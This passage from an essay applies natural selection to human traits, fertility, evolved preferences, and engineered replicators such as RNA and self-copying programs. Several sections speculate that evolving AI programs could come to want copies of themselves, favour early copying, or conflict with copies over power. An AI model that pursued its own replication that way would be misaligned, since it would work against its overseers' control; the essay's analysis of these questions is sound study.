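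Rainey's 2026 paper describes two other routes besides the inherited device. In one, AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, as he says today's large language models do. These systems can change which people have more children, but they do not form a reproducing unit with them. In the other, AI systems copy themselves and evolve, and their lineages become tied to human ones as symbiotic microbes are tied to insects. Rainey adds that AI could also give firms what they lack as reproducers, if a company's routines and knowledge were stored in a system that others could copy to start a similar company. Humans would not necessarily control any such unit. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, but they have lost most of their genes and come under the control of the cell's nucleus.

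Inheritance is the weakest part of the proposal. Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit only if babies got the microbes strictly from their mothers and picked up no others later. Devices are far from meeting that standard. Their makers replace the software every few months, millions of people use the same model, and children install what their friends have. This makes the pairs of people and devices more alike and weakens the resemblance between parent and child. Rainey calls the transition "imminently realizable", which may be true of the law that would start it, but selection would still proceed at the pace of human generations. Even if one kind of device doubled its owners' number of children and every child inherited it unchanged, it would take about 13 generations, or some 370 years, to spread from 1% of the population to 99%.

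## How strongly is selection acting on people today?

Human populations meet Lewontin's conditions, so some selection must be acting on them. Researchers estimate its strength by comparing people's traits with their number of children, which is a good measure of fitness where nearly every child survives.

### Traits and family size

In 1948, doctors began following residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, to learn what causes heart disease. *Natural selection in a contemporary human population* (Byars, Ewbank and colleagues, 2010) used the records to measure selection on traits of medical interest. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, the researchers studied 2,238 women and largely removed the effects of education, smoking and contraception. They then combined the association between each trait and number of children with the trait's estimated heritability. According to Time, they expected the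 average woman after ten generations to be 2 cm shorter and 1 kg heavier, to have her first child five months earlier and to reach menopause ten months later.

The predicted fall in height among Framingham women is 2 cm over ten generations, or 2 mm per generation. South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 cm taller than those born in 1896, mostly because they ate better and had fewer illnesses as children. Douglas Ewbank, the demographer who did the statistical work on Framingham, told Time that a new school-lunch programme could cancel out the predicted changes, but that the women would still be shorter and heavier than they would have been without selection.

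These were predictions, and observed responses to selection are rare. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes one in a historical Canadian population where large families were the norm and living conditions changed little. Women's age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years, which researchers attributed to selection. In less stable conditions, the response can be hidden. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* points out that selection strongly favoured early motherhood in the late twentieth century, even though women in Europe and the United States were having their first children later and later.

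### Genetic scores and number of children

A trait such as height reflects both genes and environment, so researchers now also measure selection on DNA directly. They usually do this with a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with a trait in a large sample of living people. If people with higher scores have more children, the variants that raise the score become more common.

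Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, applied the method to Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, using data from the Health and Retirement Study, which surveys about 20,000 people every two years. He computed scores for seven traits, including height, body mass index and schizophrenia. The clearest result was that selection was lowering the genetic tendency to stay in school by about 1.5 months of schooling per generation. Yet Americans born in 1951 had spent about six years longer in school than those born in 1876, a rise of more than two years per generation. Beauchamp warned against projecting his estimate beyond one generation.

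A much larger sample comes from Iceland, where the company deCODE genetics has DNA from a substantial part of the population and a nearly complete family tree. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. For each standard deviation increase in their genetic score for education, women had 0.084 fewer children on average and men had 0.054 fewer. Nearly all of the difference came from early births. When Kong and colleagues excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women's scores no longer predicted how many children they had.

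Turning these figures into a rate of genetic change takes one step. Suppose that parents of one sex have $\bar n$ children on average, and that one standard deviation of the score changes this number by $b$. Because a child gets half its genes from each parent, that sex changes the average score by

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{b}{\bar n}$$

per generation. This is the selection term of the Price equation applied to the score. For the women, with an average of 2.84 children, it gives $-0.084/(2 \times 2.84) = -0.015$ standard deviations, and for the men, with 2.73, about $-0.010$. The total is $-0.025$ per generation, or nearly $-0.009$ per decade. People with high scores also had their children later and so contributed to fewer generations per century, which brings the estimate to about $-0.010$ per decade. When Kong and colleagues compared the scores of people born in different years from 1940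 on, they found a decline of 0.012 per decade, which agrees within the margin of error.

The score explained only 3.7% of the differences in schooling. To estimate the effect of all the genetic influences on education, Kong and colleagues assumed that these explain 30% of the differences and that the unmeasured ones affect family size and test performance in the same way as the measured ones. On those assumptions, selection would lower average IQ by 0.3 points per decade. By comparison, measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978.

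*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) is the largest study of this kind. It computed 33 scores for 409,629 people of European descent in UK Biobank, a British health research project, and found that 23 of the scores were under significant selection. Scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health generally also predicted fewer children. The effects were again small. For example, among people who left school before 16, those whose score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder was one standard deviation higher had about 0.05 more children, according to Hugh-Jones's blog post *The natural selection paper, part 1*.

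Selection also differed between groups within Britain. It was several times stronger among people with low incomes than among people with high incomes, and it was reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with the economist Gary Becker's theory of fertility, in which higher wages make children more affordable but also increase the earnings lost for each hour spent on childcare. In their model, the lost earnings matter more for poorer people and single parents, while the two effects roughly cancel for richer people. If so, selection depends on wages and childcare, and either could change within a decade.

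*Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* found stronger selection among low-income and unmarried parents, as the theory predicts, but not among younger or less educated ones. According to PsyPost, Americans with genetic scores for better self-rated health had more children, contrary to the British pattern.

### What could be wrong with the scores

Population structure can bias estimates of selection. If families in one region are larger for religious reasons, a variant that happens to be common there will appear to raise fertility even if it has no effect. Researchers reduce the problem by studying people of similar ancestry and adjusting for the main patterns of relatedness in the sample. Kong and colleagues adjusted for 20 such patterns, and Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui for 100. These adjustments can still miss finer patterns.

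Comparisons between birth cohorts can mislead in a different way, because the older members of a sample are survivors. Icelanders with high education scores tended to live longer, so those born before 1940 who were still alive to give blood had higher scores than their generation as a whole. When everyone born since 1910 was included, the score appeared to fall by 0.018 per decade, 1.5 times as fast as among those born from 1940 on. Volunteers are also unrepresentative. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui reweighted UK Biobank to match the population from which it recruited, the effects grew by an average of 48%.

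Cohorts can also differ because society changed. Conley, Laidley and colleagues (2016), in *Assortative mating and differential fertility by phenotype and genotype*, examined Americans born between 1920 and 1955. They found that the gap in family size between more and less educated people widened over that period, but found no evidence that genes contributed to the widening. Inferring genetic change from schooling and family size alone would have given the wrong trend.

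Education scores measure upbringing as well as biology. Parents who have the variants tend to provide a home that favours schooling, so a child's score predicts schooling partly because it is correlated with that home. In 2018 Kong and colleagues tested this with the variants that Icelandic parents had not passed on. These predicted the children's education about 30% as strongly as the variants the children had inherited. The finding does not affect the counts of children, and the variants are becoming rarer whatever their effects. But it weakens the inference from a falling score to a falling capacity for education, and therefore the extrapolation to IQ.

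### Selection over ten thousand years

Data from living people cover only one or two generations of selection, while ancient DNA covers hundreds. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, together with 6,438 modern people. The main difficulty is migration, because a variant can become more common when newcomers who carry it arrive. The researchers therefore tested, for each of 9.7 million variants, whether the date when a person lived helped predict the variant's frequency after adjusting for that person's relatedness to everyone else in the sample.

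They found 479 places in the genome where, with a probability above 99% for each, selection had pushed a variant in a consistent direction. The median selection coefficient was 0.86%, which in their equation means the odds of finding the variant rise by about 0.43% per generation. Over 10,000 years, or 345 generations, the odds grow about 4.4-fold, enough to take a variant from 5% of the population's gene copies to 19%.

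Some variants spread much faster. One that raises the risk of coeliac disease, an intolerance to gluten, rose from almost nothing to about 20% in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected against some infection. Other variants rose and then fell. A variant of the gene *TYK2* that makes people with two copies highly susceptible to tuberculosis rose to about 9% by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to 3%. Akbari and colleagues think such reversals were common. If selection had always acted this steadily on so many variants, populations would by now differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do so at only a handful.

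It is more certain that selection has acted than how many variants it acted on. The raw test statistic was inflated almost fivefold, so Akbari and colleagues set their threshold at the point where a stricter one no longer made the selected variants more likely to affect traits in living people. Earlier studies had reported selection at 38 places in the genome outside a gene-dense immune region, and 20 of these failed the test. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) reported only 31 signals from 7,244 people in five parts of the world. Its sample was smaller and spread more thinly, so the results do not conflict, but the figure of 479 selected variants comes from a new method that others have yet to repeat. Even by that method, steady selection accounts for only about 2% of the changes in variant frequencies, and drift, migration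 and fluctuating selection account for the rest.

Akbari and colleagues also found that the polygenic score that predicts years of schooling today rose by 0.63 standard deviations over ten millennia, mostly more than 2,000 years ago. Migration can produce such trends if it isn't corrected for. The score for height showed a very strong trend that disappeared when they corrected for relatedness. The schooling trend remained after the same correction, and also when they calculated the score with weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history is unrelated. Nobody knows how these variants affected people who had no schools.

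Selection on that score has since reversed. The two scores are not identical, but at Iceland's rate of 0.010 per decade, selection would have to keep its present direction for about 630 years to undo the change of 0.63. That rate is some 16 times as fast as the ancient average. The record gives little reason to expect selection to keep one direction for that long. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* lists further reversals between past and present, in the scores for women's height and men's body mass index.

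### Would inherited fertility end population decline?

All of these traits affect family size only slightly. Selection should act most strongly on the tendency to have many children, if that tendency is inherited. In 2015 Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated that common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in how many children women in Britain and the Netherlands have. Twin studies often give higher figures. In UK Biobank, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found a correlation of 0.1 between how many children people had and how many their parents had, each relative to their own generation. That correlation includes any effect of family example as well as genes.

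An illustration shows what such numbers imply. Let the average person have 1.5 children, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and let the heritability be 0.1. If children matched their parents exactly, selection would raise the average, as in Fisher's theorem, by the variance divided by the mean:

$$S = \frac{1.3^2}{1.5} \approx 1.13$$

The next generation inherits a tenth of this, so average fertility rises by about 0.11 children if nothing else changes. With a heritability of 0.1 and a constant standard deviation, fertility would take about six generations, or 170 years, to reach the 2.1 children per woman that keep a population stable. By then, the number of births per generation would have fallen to a third of its starting level. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility would reach 2.1 in two generations.

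Jason Collins and Lionel Page applied this reasoning to world population in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The United Nations, which at the time projected 11.2 billion people in 2100, assumes that fertility in countries that already have small families will settle around a long-run average. Collins and Page kept the structure of the UN forecast but replaced the fixed average with one that rises as the children of large families make up more of each generation. In their forecast, fertility in Europe and North America rises and the world's population keeps growing.

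The logic is sound, and it corrects an omission, since a forecast with a fixed average implicitly sets heritability to zero. But selection changes fertility slowly compared with the other influences on it. In the demographic transition, death rates fall and birth rates follow. Women in England and Wales had about five children each in the 1870s and about two in the 1930s. South Korea's fertility fell from six children per woman in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023. That is a fall of more than two children per generation, about twenty times the rise in the illustration. Fertility has also kept falling where families were already small. Finland's fell from 1.87 in 2010 to 1.26 in 2023, which would cancel more than five generations of selection at the illustrated rate. The United Nations now expects about 10.2 billion people in 2100, a billion fewer than it expected when Collins and Page wrote.

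A further objection is that the heritability of fertility changes with circumstances. Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen compared Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910 with others born between 1953 and 1964, and found that the genetic influence on family size varied widely with sex and year of birth. Genes that make people want children have little effect on family size until people can prevent pregnancy, at which point genes for early puberty stop mattering much. If conditions change every generation, selection keeps shifting to different genes. Collins and Page's argument requires conditions to stay the same long enough for the same families to keep having more children. Conditions were not that stable in the twentieth century, but they might be during a long period of cheap contraception and settled customs.

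### Communities with large families

Religious communities can keep such conditions stable for their own members. The best-documented case is the Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology and mostly leave school at 14. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania counted about 178,000 of them in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024. With hardly any converts, the population grew 3.4% a year, doubling about every 20 years.

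Family size and retention account almost exactly for the growth of the Amish population. Amish couples have about six children, and roughly 85% of the children join the church as adults. Each couple therefore contributes 5.1 members to the next generation, so the community should multiply by 2.55 per generation. Its growth of 3.4% a year multiplies it by 2.6 over a 28-year generation. The loss of 15% of each generation slows this growth but is far too small to stop it.

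At the same rate, there would be 100 million Amish in the 2180s. They would run short of farmland long before that, and those who take up other work may want fewer children. The Hutterites, whose colonies grew so fast before 1950, had about ten children per married woman in the middle of the century and around half as many by its end. Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews in Israel have about 6.5 children per woman, and their population grew from 750,000 in 2009 to more than 1.3 million in 2023. Their fertility was even higher before the government cut child allowances in 2003, so it too responds to policy.

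The Amish pass on the custom of having large families mainly by teaching, and those who leave usually have smaller families than the relatives who stayed. But Amish genes spread along with the customs, even genes that don't help their carriers. The variant that causes Ellis–van Creveld syndrome, a form of dwarfism, is unusually common among the Amish of Lancaster County because one of the founding couples brought it. It becomes more common in North America every year because its carriers belong to a community with large families.

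How closely humans resemble a population under selection therefore depends heavily on the timescale. Over decades, genetic selection is detectable only in very large samples, and changes in schooling, diet or the price of childcare easily outweigh it, so leaving it out of a forecast makes almost no difference. Over millennia, it has changed immunity, skin colour and probably much else, though its direction has often reversed. Its effect over one to three centuries is the hardest to judge. Genes for larger families could raise fertility noticeably in that time, but only if their effects stayed the same for several generations, which has not happened since the demographic transition began. Communities that teach their children to have large families are more likely to change a population over this period, because they can more than double in a generation. Whether they do depends on how many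 of the children stay and whether those who stay continue to want large families.

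## Which objectives does selection favour?

Amish parents teach their children to value large families, and partly for that reason more people hold that value every year. The same can happen to any objective, meaning whatever a system acts to bring about, if three premises hold:

1. Members of a population have different objectives.
2. Offspring or copies tend to have the objectives of the systems they came from.
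3. Systems with some objectives leave more offspring or copies than systems with others.

Selection makes an objective more common if systems with that objective produce more copies of themselves. The objective doesn't have to refer to reproduction. Hunger makes an animal look for food, for example, and animals that eat leave more offspring than animals that starve.

The premises are Lewontin's conditions with objectives as the trait, so the argument is as sound as the theory of natural selection wherever they hold. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has applied it to AI systems. But people use it to support three different conclusions:

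- Evolved systems will want to reproduce.
- Evolved systems will act as if they wanted to reproduce, whatever they actually want.
- Evolved systems will want things that led to reproduction in the past.

In a stable environment, nobody could tell from a system's behaviour whether it wants to reproduce or wants things that lead to reproduction. If something new stops those things from leading to reproduction, a system that wants to reproduce, or acts as if it did, will find another way to have offspring, while a system that wants the things themselves will go on pursuing them.

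### Contraception and adaptation execution

Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and they use it knowing this. If they wanted descendants above all, they would use it only to time births. Instead, fertility has fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, regard the fall in family size during a period of rising incomes as striking evidence that people give up offspring for other goods. Sperm donation is further evidence. It can give a man hundreds of children, and many sperm banks pay their donors, yet few men take the opportunity. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered one donor to stop after he had fathered at least 550 children.

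The standard explanation comes from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers" in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it helped ancestors or their relatives to reproduce. It responds to whatever the organism encounters, whether or not the response still helps. A woman salts her eggs because she likes the taste, not because she is trying to have more children, and she likes the taste because salt helped her ancestors reproduce. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), Symons likewise treats every claim that a trait is an adaptation as a claim about the past.

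*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives an example of an evolved mechanism misfiring. Inbreeding harms offspring, and for most of human history children who grew up together were usually siblings. People appear to have evolved a mechanism that reduces sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in early childhood. It had the same effect on unrelated children raised together in small groups in Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements. They later showed little sexual interest in one another, even though avoiding these partners brought no genetic benefit.

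Treating a chess program as if it were trying to win predicts its moves very well, even though it just executes instructions, because it keeps finding good moves in positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, treating animals as if they were trying to have as many offspring as possible often works well when they live in the conditions in which they evolved. The same assumption gives bad predictions for people with access to contraception, because they did not keep finding ways to have more children.

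Human evolution is therefore evidence that evolved systems pursue things that used to lead to reproduction, but it doesn't show that every evolved system must. Tooby and Cosmides thought that a goal such as having as many offspring as possible was probably impossible to build into any computational system. That seems too strong, because a program could count its running copies and choose whichever action it expected to increase the count. It would often choose badly, but it would still have that goal, just as a chess program's goal is to win even though it can't calculate every consequence of a move.

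### Why people want more than offspring

People value food, warmth and status for their own sake and not merely as means to having children, which seems odd if selection favours only reproduction. Economists have studied this question by comparing how fast lineages with different inherited preferences would grow. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2026) applies this approach to economic preferences in general.

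The usual answer is that individuals lack information that selection has built into their preferences. Nobody is born knowing that a child benefits when its parents have different immune genes. Some studies suggest that people like the smell of partners whose immune genes differ from their own, and if so, they don't need to know this. But individuals also know things that no inherited rule could contain, such as where the fruit is ripe this week. Rayo and Robson show that behaviour can be optimal if selection shapes what individuals like and individuals use local knowledge to get it.

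Learning from one's own offspring is a poor substitute for an inherited preference because each individual has so few. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, for an average of 1.67. Option B yields two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one, for an average of 1.33. Someone who tries each option once, keeps the one that did better and tosses a coin if they tie will settle on A only two times in three, for an average of 1.56. Someone who inherits a preference for A always chooses it and has 7% more offspring, enough for that lineage to double relative to the experimenters in ten generations. Much of the evidence also arrives too late, because fitness plays out over more than a lifetime, as Michael Price and James Jones point out in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic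 probability weighting for decisions under risk*.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) add that people misunderstand how their actions lead to results. Attaching pleasure or aversion to intermediate steps can partly correct for this, which may explain why people avoid situations that would tempt them even when they could refuse the temptation.

All of these explanations assume that individuals lack relevant information. In Rayo and Robson's model, an individual who had all of it would do best by wanting only offspring. Humans were never in that position, but some engineered replicators might be. A program can count its copies within seconds, read the records of earlier versions and run thousands of trials. The fact that humans evolved to want things besides offspring is therefore weak evidence that such a program would not come to want copies of itself.

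### Probability matching

Comparing growth rates also gives exact results about risk. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, consider individuals who live for one period and choose once between actions $a$ and $b$. Each inherits a probability $f$ of choosing $a$. All individuals face the same environment, which favours $a$ with probability $p$. When it favours $a$, everyone who chose $a$ has $m$ offspring and everyone who chose $b$ has none. Otherwise the reverse happens.

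In a large lineage, a share $f$ of the members choose $a$. The lineage therefore multiplies by $mf$ when the environment favours $a$ and by $m(1-f)$ when it favours $b$. Over $T$ generations the environment favours $a$ about $pT$ times, so a lineage that starts with one member reaches about

$$N_T \approx (mf)^{pT}\,\big(m(1-f)\big)^{(1-p)T}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $T$ gives the growth rate per generation:

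$$g(f) = \ln m + p\ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, which requires $p/f = (1-p)/(1-f)$ and hence $f = p$. The fastest-growing lineage therefore divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds, which is called probability matching.

Let $p$ be 0.7 and $m$ be 2. The table compares the average growth factor for one generation with the factor by which a lineage typically grows per generation in the long run.

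| Members choosing $a$ | Average growth in one generation | Typical long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.40 | 0 (extinction) |
| 90% | 1.32 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Always choosing $a$ gives the highest average, but the lineage dies out the first time the environment favours $b$. The 90/10 lineage beats the 70/30 lineage by a factor of 9/7 whenever $a$ succeeds and falls behind by a factor of 3 whenever $b$ does. If $a$ succeeds in 35 of 50 generations, the 70/30 lineage ends up larger by a factor of

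$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^{35} \times 3^{15} \approx 2{,}170$$

The 90/10 lineage has about a 4% chance of still being ahead after 50 generations, which happens if $b$ succeeds nine times or fewer.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that the growth lost by choosing the wrong split equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Near the best split, doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss, so small errors reduce growth only slightly. A lineage that split 75/25 would fall behind by a factor of only about 1.4 over the same 50 generations.

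Exact matching depends on the wrong choice producing no offspring. If the right choice yields three offspring and the wrong one yields one, Brennan and Lo's general formula shows that choosing $a$ 90% of the time is best. If the yields are two and one, always choosing $a$ is best. Exact matching also requires that all individuals face the same conditions in each generation. If conditions varied independently between individuals, about 70% of those choosing $a$ would succeed in every generation, and a lineage that always chose $a$ would grow fastest.

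Ants, bees, fish, pigeons and people have shown probability matching in experiments. When a coin lands heads 70% of the time, people asked to predict its tosses often guess heads about 70% of the time. This makes them right 58% of the time, but they would be right 70% of the time if they always guessed heads. Brennan and Lo offer their model as an explanation, but in the model an individual chooses once in its life, while participants in experiments choose hundreds of times and could learn to do better. In 2002 David Shanks, Richard Tunney and John McCarthy found that most people stopped matching if they had enough practice, feedback and money at stake. The model fits desert plants better, since some of their seeds stay dormant each year and survive if the rains fail.

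### Risk and patience

The same arithmetic produces an aversion to shared risk. Suppose that members of one type always have three offspring, while members of another all have two or all have four, depending on a single coin toss each generation. Both types average three, but over two generations the steady type grows by a factor of 9 and the risky type typically by $2 \times 4 = 8$. After 50 generations, the steady type is usually about 19 times as numerous. To keep up, the risky type would need 4.5 offspring in good generations, since $2 \times 4.5 = 9$. If each individual tossed its own coin, the good and bad results would balance within every generation and the types would grow equally fast.

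Selection should therefore make individuals more averse to risks that they share with others than to equally large private risks. Robson and Robalino point out that such preferences are not purely selfish, because a gamble's value to an individual depends on what happens to everyone else. In 2013 Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes showed that this difference in risk aversion disappears if births and deaths occur continuously at rates that do not depend on age. Robson and Samuelson replied that it generally returns when those rates vary with age, as they do in humans.

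Robson and Robalino also describe an experiment that Robalino carried out with Ryan Oprea. Participants could stack up to 50 boxes and earned money for each, unless a laser fired at a random height hit the stack. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25, but people playing alone stacked 19.5 on average. They took slightly less risk when the same choice and the same laser also determined the earnings of 30 others. They were also more careful when they shared only the laser, so concern about gambling with other people's money may not explain the difference. The result supports the theory, but the effect was about the size of the usual difference between men and women in risk-taking, so it doesn't show that shared risk matters much to most decisions.

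How much patience selection favours depends on population growth and mortality. An offspring next year counts for less than one now because the parent may die first and because, in a growing population, each newborn will be a smaller share of the total. If the population multiplies by $\lambda$ each year and a fraction $S$ of adults survive the year, $\lambda/S$ offspring next year are worth one now. With growth of 1% and survival of 98%, that is 1.03, a discount rate of about 3% a year. In a population of programs that doubled every day, a copy made tomorrow would count for half as much as one made today, so selection would strongly favour copying early.

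Human populations grew very slowly over most of their history, so the formula gives a discount rate close to the death rate, perhaps 2% a year. Many estimates of people's actual discount rates are nearer 5%. Robson and Robalino suggest that rare disasters could explain the gap. A disaster that strikes once a century on average and kills 97% of the population adds only about one percentage point to each person's annual risk of dying, but it reduces long-run growth by 3.5 points. They cite genetic evidence that the number of ancestors of modern humans once fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000. The explanation remains speculative because this evidence, even if correct, shows one long crash rather than a disaster every century.

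### Hamilton's rule

Selection can still favour individuals that help others. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins called genes selfish because the genes that spread are those that increase their own copying. A gene can do this by making its carrier help others that carry it.

The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when this succeeds. Take a rare gene that makes its carrier give up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more. Each of the carrier's offspring would have inherited the gene with probability 1/2, so the sacrifice costs half a copy on average. The sibling has the gene with probability 1/2 and would pass it to half of the three extra offspring, which gives $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 3 = 0.75$ copies. The gene spreads because 0.75 is more than 0.5. In general, selection favours helping if

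$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to share the helper's genes than a random member of the population. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Alan Krakauer tested Hamilton's rule on wild turkeys in California, where some males father no young themselves but help a brother court females. He estimated that helpers and the males they helped had an average relatedness of 0.42. Males with helpers fathered about 6.1 more young than males who courted alone, and a lone male fathered about 0.9. Helping was therefore equivalent to fathering about $0.42 \times 6.1 = 2.6$ young, more than the 0.9 a helper gave up by not courting alone.

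Neither a turkey nor a person who loves a sister needs to calculate relatedness. The person's affection is real even though it evolved because it helped genes to spread, and it can extend beyond its evolutionary basis, as when parents love an adopted child. An individual's genes also don't all benefit from the same behaviour, so the individual has no single "genetic interest" to be selfish about. Tooby and Cosmides note that sexual reproduction divides the genome into sets of genes that spread under different conditions. Mitochondrial genes normally pass only through mothers, so sons don't help them spread. In many plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from producing pollen, which can leave more resources for seeds.

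### Reciprocity and partly moral preferences

Unrelated individuals can also gain by helping each other in turn, as Robert Trivers argued in 1971. Suppose that help costs the giver $c$ and is worth $b$ to the receiver, and that after each exchange the two meet again with probability $w$. Partners who help as long as the other does expect $(b-c)/(1-w)$ each. Someone who takes help once and gives none gets $b$ and nothing afterwards. Helping pays if

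$$w > \frac{c}{b}$$

If helping raises the recipient's fitness by 3 and lowers the helper's by 1, selection favours reciprocity only if the chance that the two meet again is above one third. Partners must also recognise each other and remember what happened, so reciprocity fails among systems that can cheat and return under a new name.

Reciprocity can be entirely self-interested, but selection can also favour people who care about doing the right thing. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews models in which individuals inherit preferences, the preferences determine how they act, and the actions determine how many offspring they have. In 2013 Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proved a general result for cases in which people cannot observe each other's preferences. Let $\pi(x, y)$ be the material payoff to someone who does $x$ when the partner does $y$. The preferences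 that resist invasion by others are those of a person who maximises

$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

The first part is self-interest. The second is what the person would get if the partner did the same, which captures the moral question "what if everyone did that?" The weight $\kappa$ equals the degree of assortative matching, which is how much more likely people with a rare preference are than others to meet someone who has it. If people meet at random in a large population, $\kappa$ is zero and selfishness is stable. For siblings who each inherit their preferences from a randomly chosen parent, $\kappa$ is 1/2.

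In the simple case of giving help, this reduces to Hamilton's rule with $\kappa$ in place of $r$. The results differ from ordinary altruism when the value of an action depends on what others do. Suppose two people each gain 3 from a project only if both contribute, and contributing costs 1. An altruist who knows that the partner won't contribute has no reason to contribute, because it would help nobody. A person with Alger and Weibull's preferences gets $-(1-\kappa) + 2\kappa = 3\kappa - 1$ from contributing, and so contributes anyway if $\kappa$ is above one third.

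If others can see a person's preferences, selection can favour unselfishness even without assortative matching, because people treat someone better if they know that person keeps promises or punishes cheats. But as Samuelson notes in his lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution*, someone who only appeared to have such preferences would get the same treatment without the sacrifice of acting on them. Selection would then favour imitators, so what evolves depends on how easily people can fake the signs.

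### Exact copies

With a relatedness of 1, Hamilton's rule becomes $b > c$. Selection then favours any sacrifice that adds more to another copy's reproduction than it takes from that of the one making it. If a program shut itself down so that a copy elsewhere could make two more, its type would gain. Aphids come close to this because they can reproduce without sex. In some species, young aphids often die defending the plant growth where their clone lives. Patrick Abbot and colleagues found in 2001 that aphids that moved in with another clone contributed little to its defence and put more into their own development.

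Identical programs won't necessarily cooperate. Relatedness describes what selection would favour over many generations, but a newly copied program has the objectives of its original. If the original acts to keep its own machine running, two copies on different machines will conflict when there is only enough power for one. They would cooperate if their objective concerned the fate of all copies, or if each chose the action that would be best if every copy chose it. Alger and Weibull's formula gives this second rule when $\kappa$ is 1.

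Selection for cooperation also requires competition between types, so it cannot act in a population of exact copies. If the copies compete only with each other for a fixed number of places, helping one displaces another and the type gains nothing. If a mutation produces a copy that accepts help without giving any, that copy's relatedness to its helpers is no longer 1 at the mutated part of the program, so the mutation can spread unless help goes mostly to other helpers. Even where exact copies do cooperate, Hamilton's rule is no basis for expecting them to treat anyone else well.

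### When the argument goes through

Objectives that favour reproduction spread only if a system's objectives affect how many copies it leaves. If someone else decides what to copy, the objectives that suit that person spread. Selection must also spread the objective faster than copying errors remove it, and the objective's advantage must last long enough, in a large enough population, to outweigh drift.

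Even when all of these conditions hold, selection acts on objectives only through behaviour. Two objectives that lead to the same behaviour in every situation a population meets have the same fitness, so either could become universal by chance or because it arose first. It therefore does not follow from selection alone that evolved systems will want to reproduce. A desire for descendants has an advantage over a desire for things that usually lead to them only if changing circumstances repeatedly make the two desires lead to different behaviour, and if the systems can predict well enough which actions will produce descendants. Even then, the desire for descendants may have no advantage over an unrelated objective if agents with that objective reproduce as a means of achieving it.

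## Have engineered replicators evolved in practice?

The question of which objectives selection favours matters only if the replicators evolve, and some engineered ones have. Biologists have watched viral RNA and altered bacteria change over hundreds of generations, and computer scientists have seen self-copying programs turn into parasites and acquire the ability to calculate. Computer viruses and worms have spread to millions of machines, but nearly every new version came from a person editing the code.

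### RNA in a test tube

The earliest of these experiments put a natural molecule in an artificial setting. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, took RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In an infected cell, this RNA carries the instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In the test tube, the researchers supplied the enzyme, so the RNA needed only the sequences that the enzyme recognises. They let the RNA multiply for 20 minutes, moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube, and repeated this for 74 transfers. Along the way they cut the time per tube to 5 minutes, which favoured molecules that could be copied quickly.

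All the variation came from the enzyme's copying mistakes. The RNA had to double between three and four times to recover from each dilution, or about 270 times in all. The whole experiment needed less than 14 hours of copying.

RNA able to infect bacteria stopped appearing after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme now made RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and since each molecule weighed 17% as much, it made new molecules $2.6/0.17 \approx 15$ times as fast. Shortening alone would explain a factor of about 6, so Mills and colleagues thought the molecule had also come to interact more efficiently with the enzyme. Anyone who wanted the RNA for making viruses would have lost the product in under two hours, because replication in the tube did not depend on the RNA's ability to infect bacteria.

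### Parasites in Tierra

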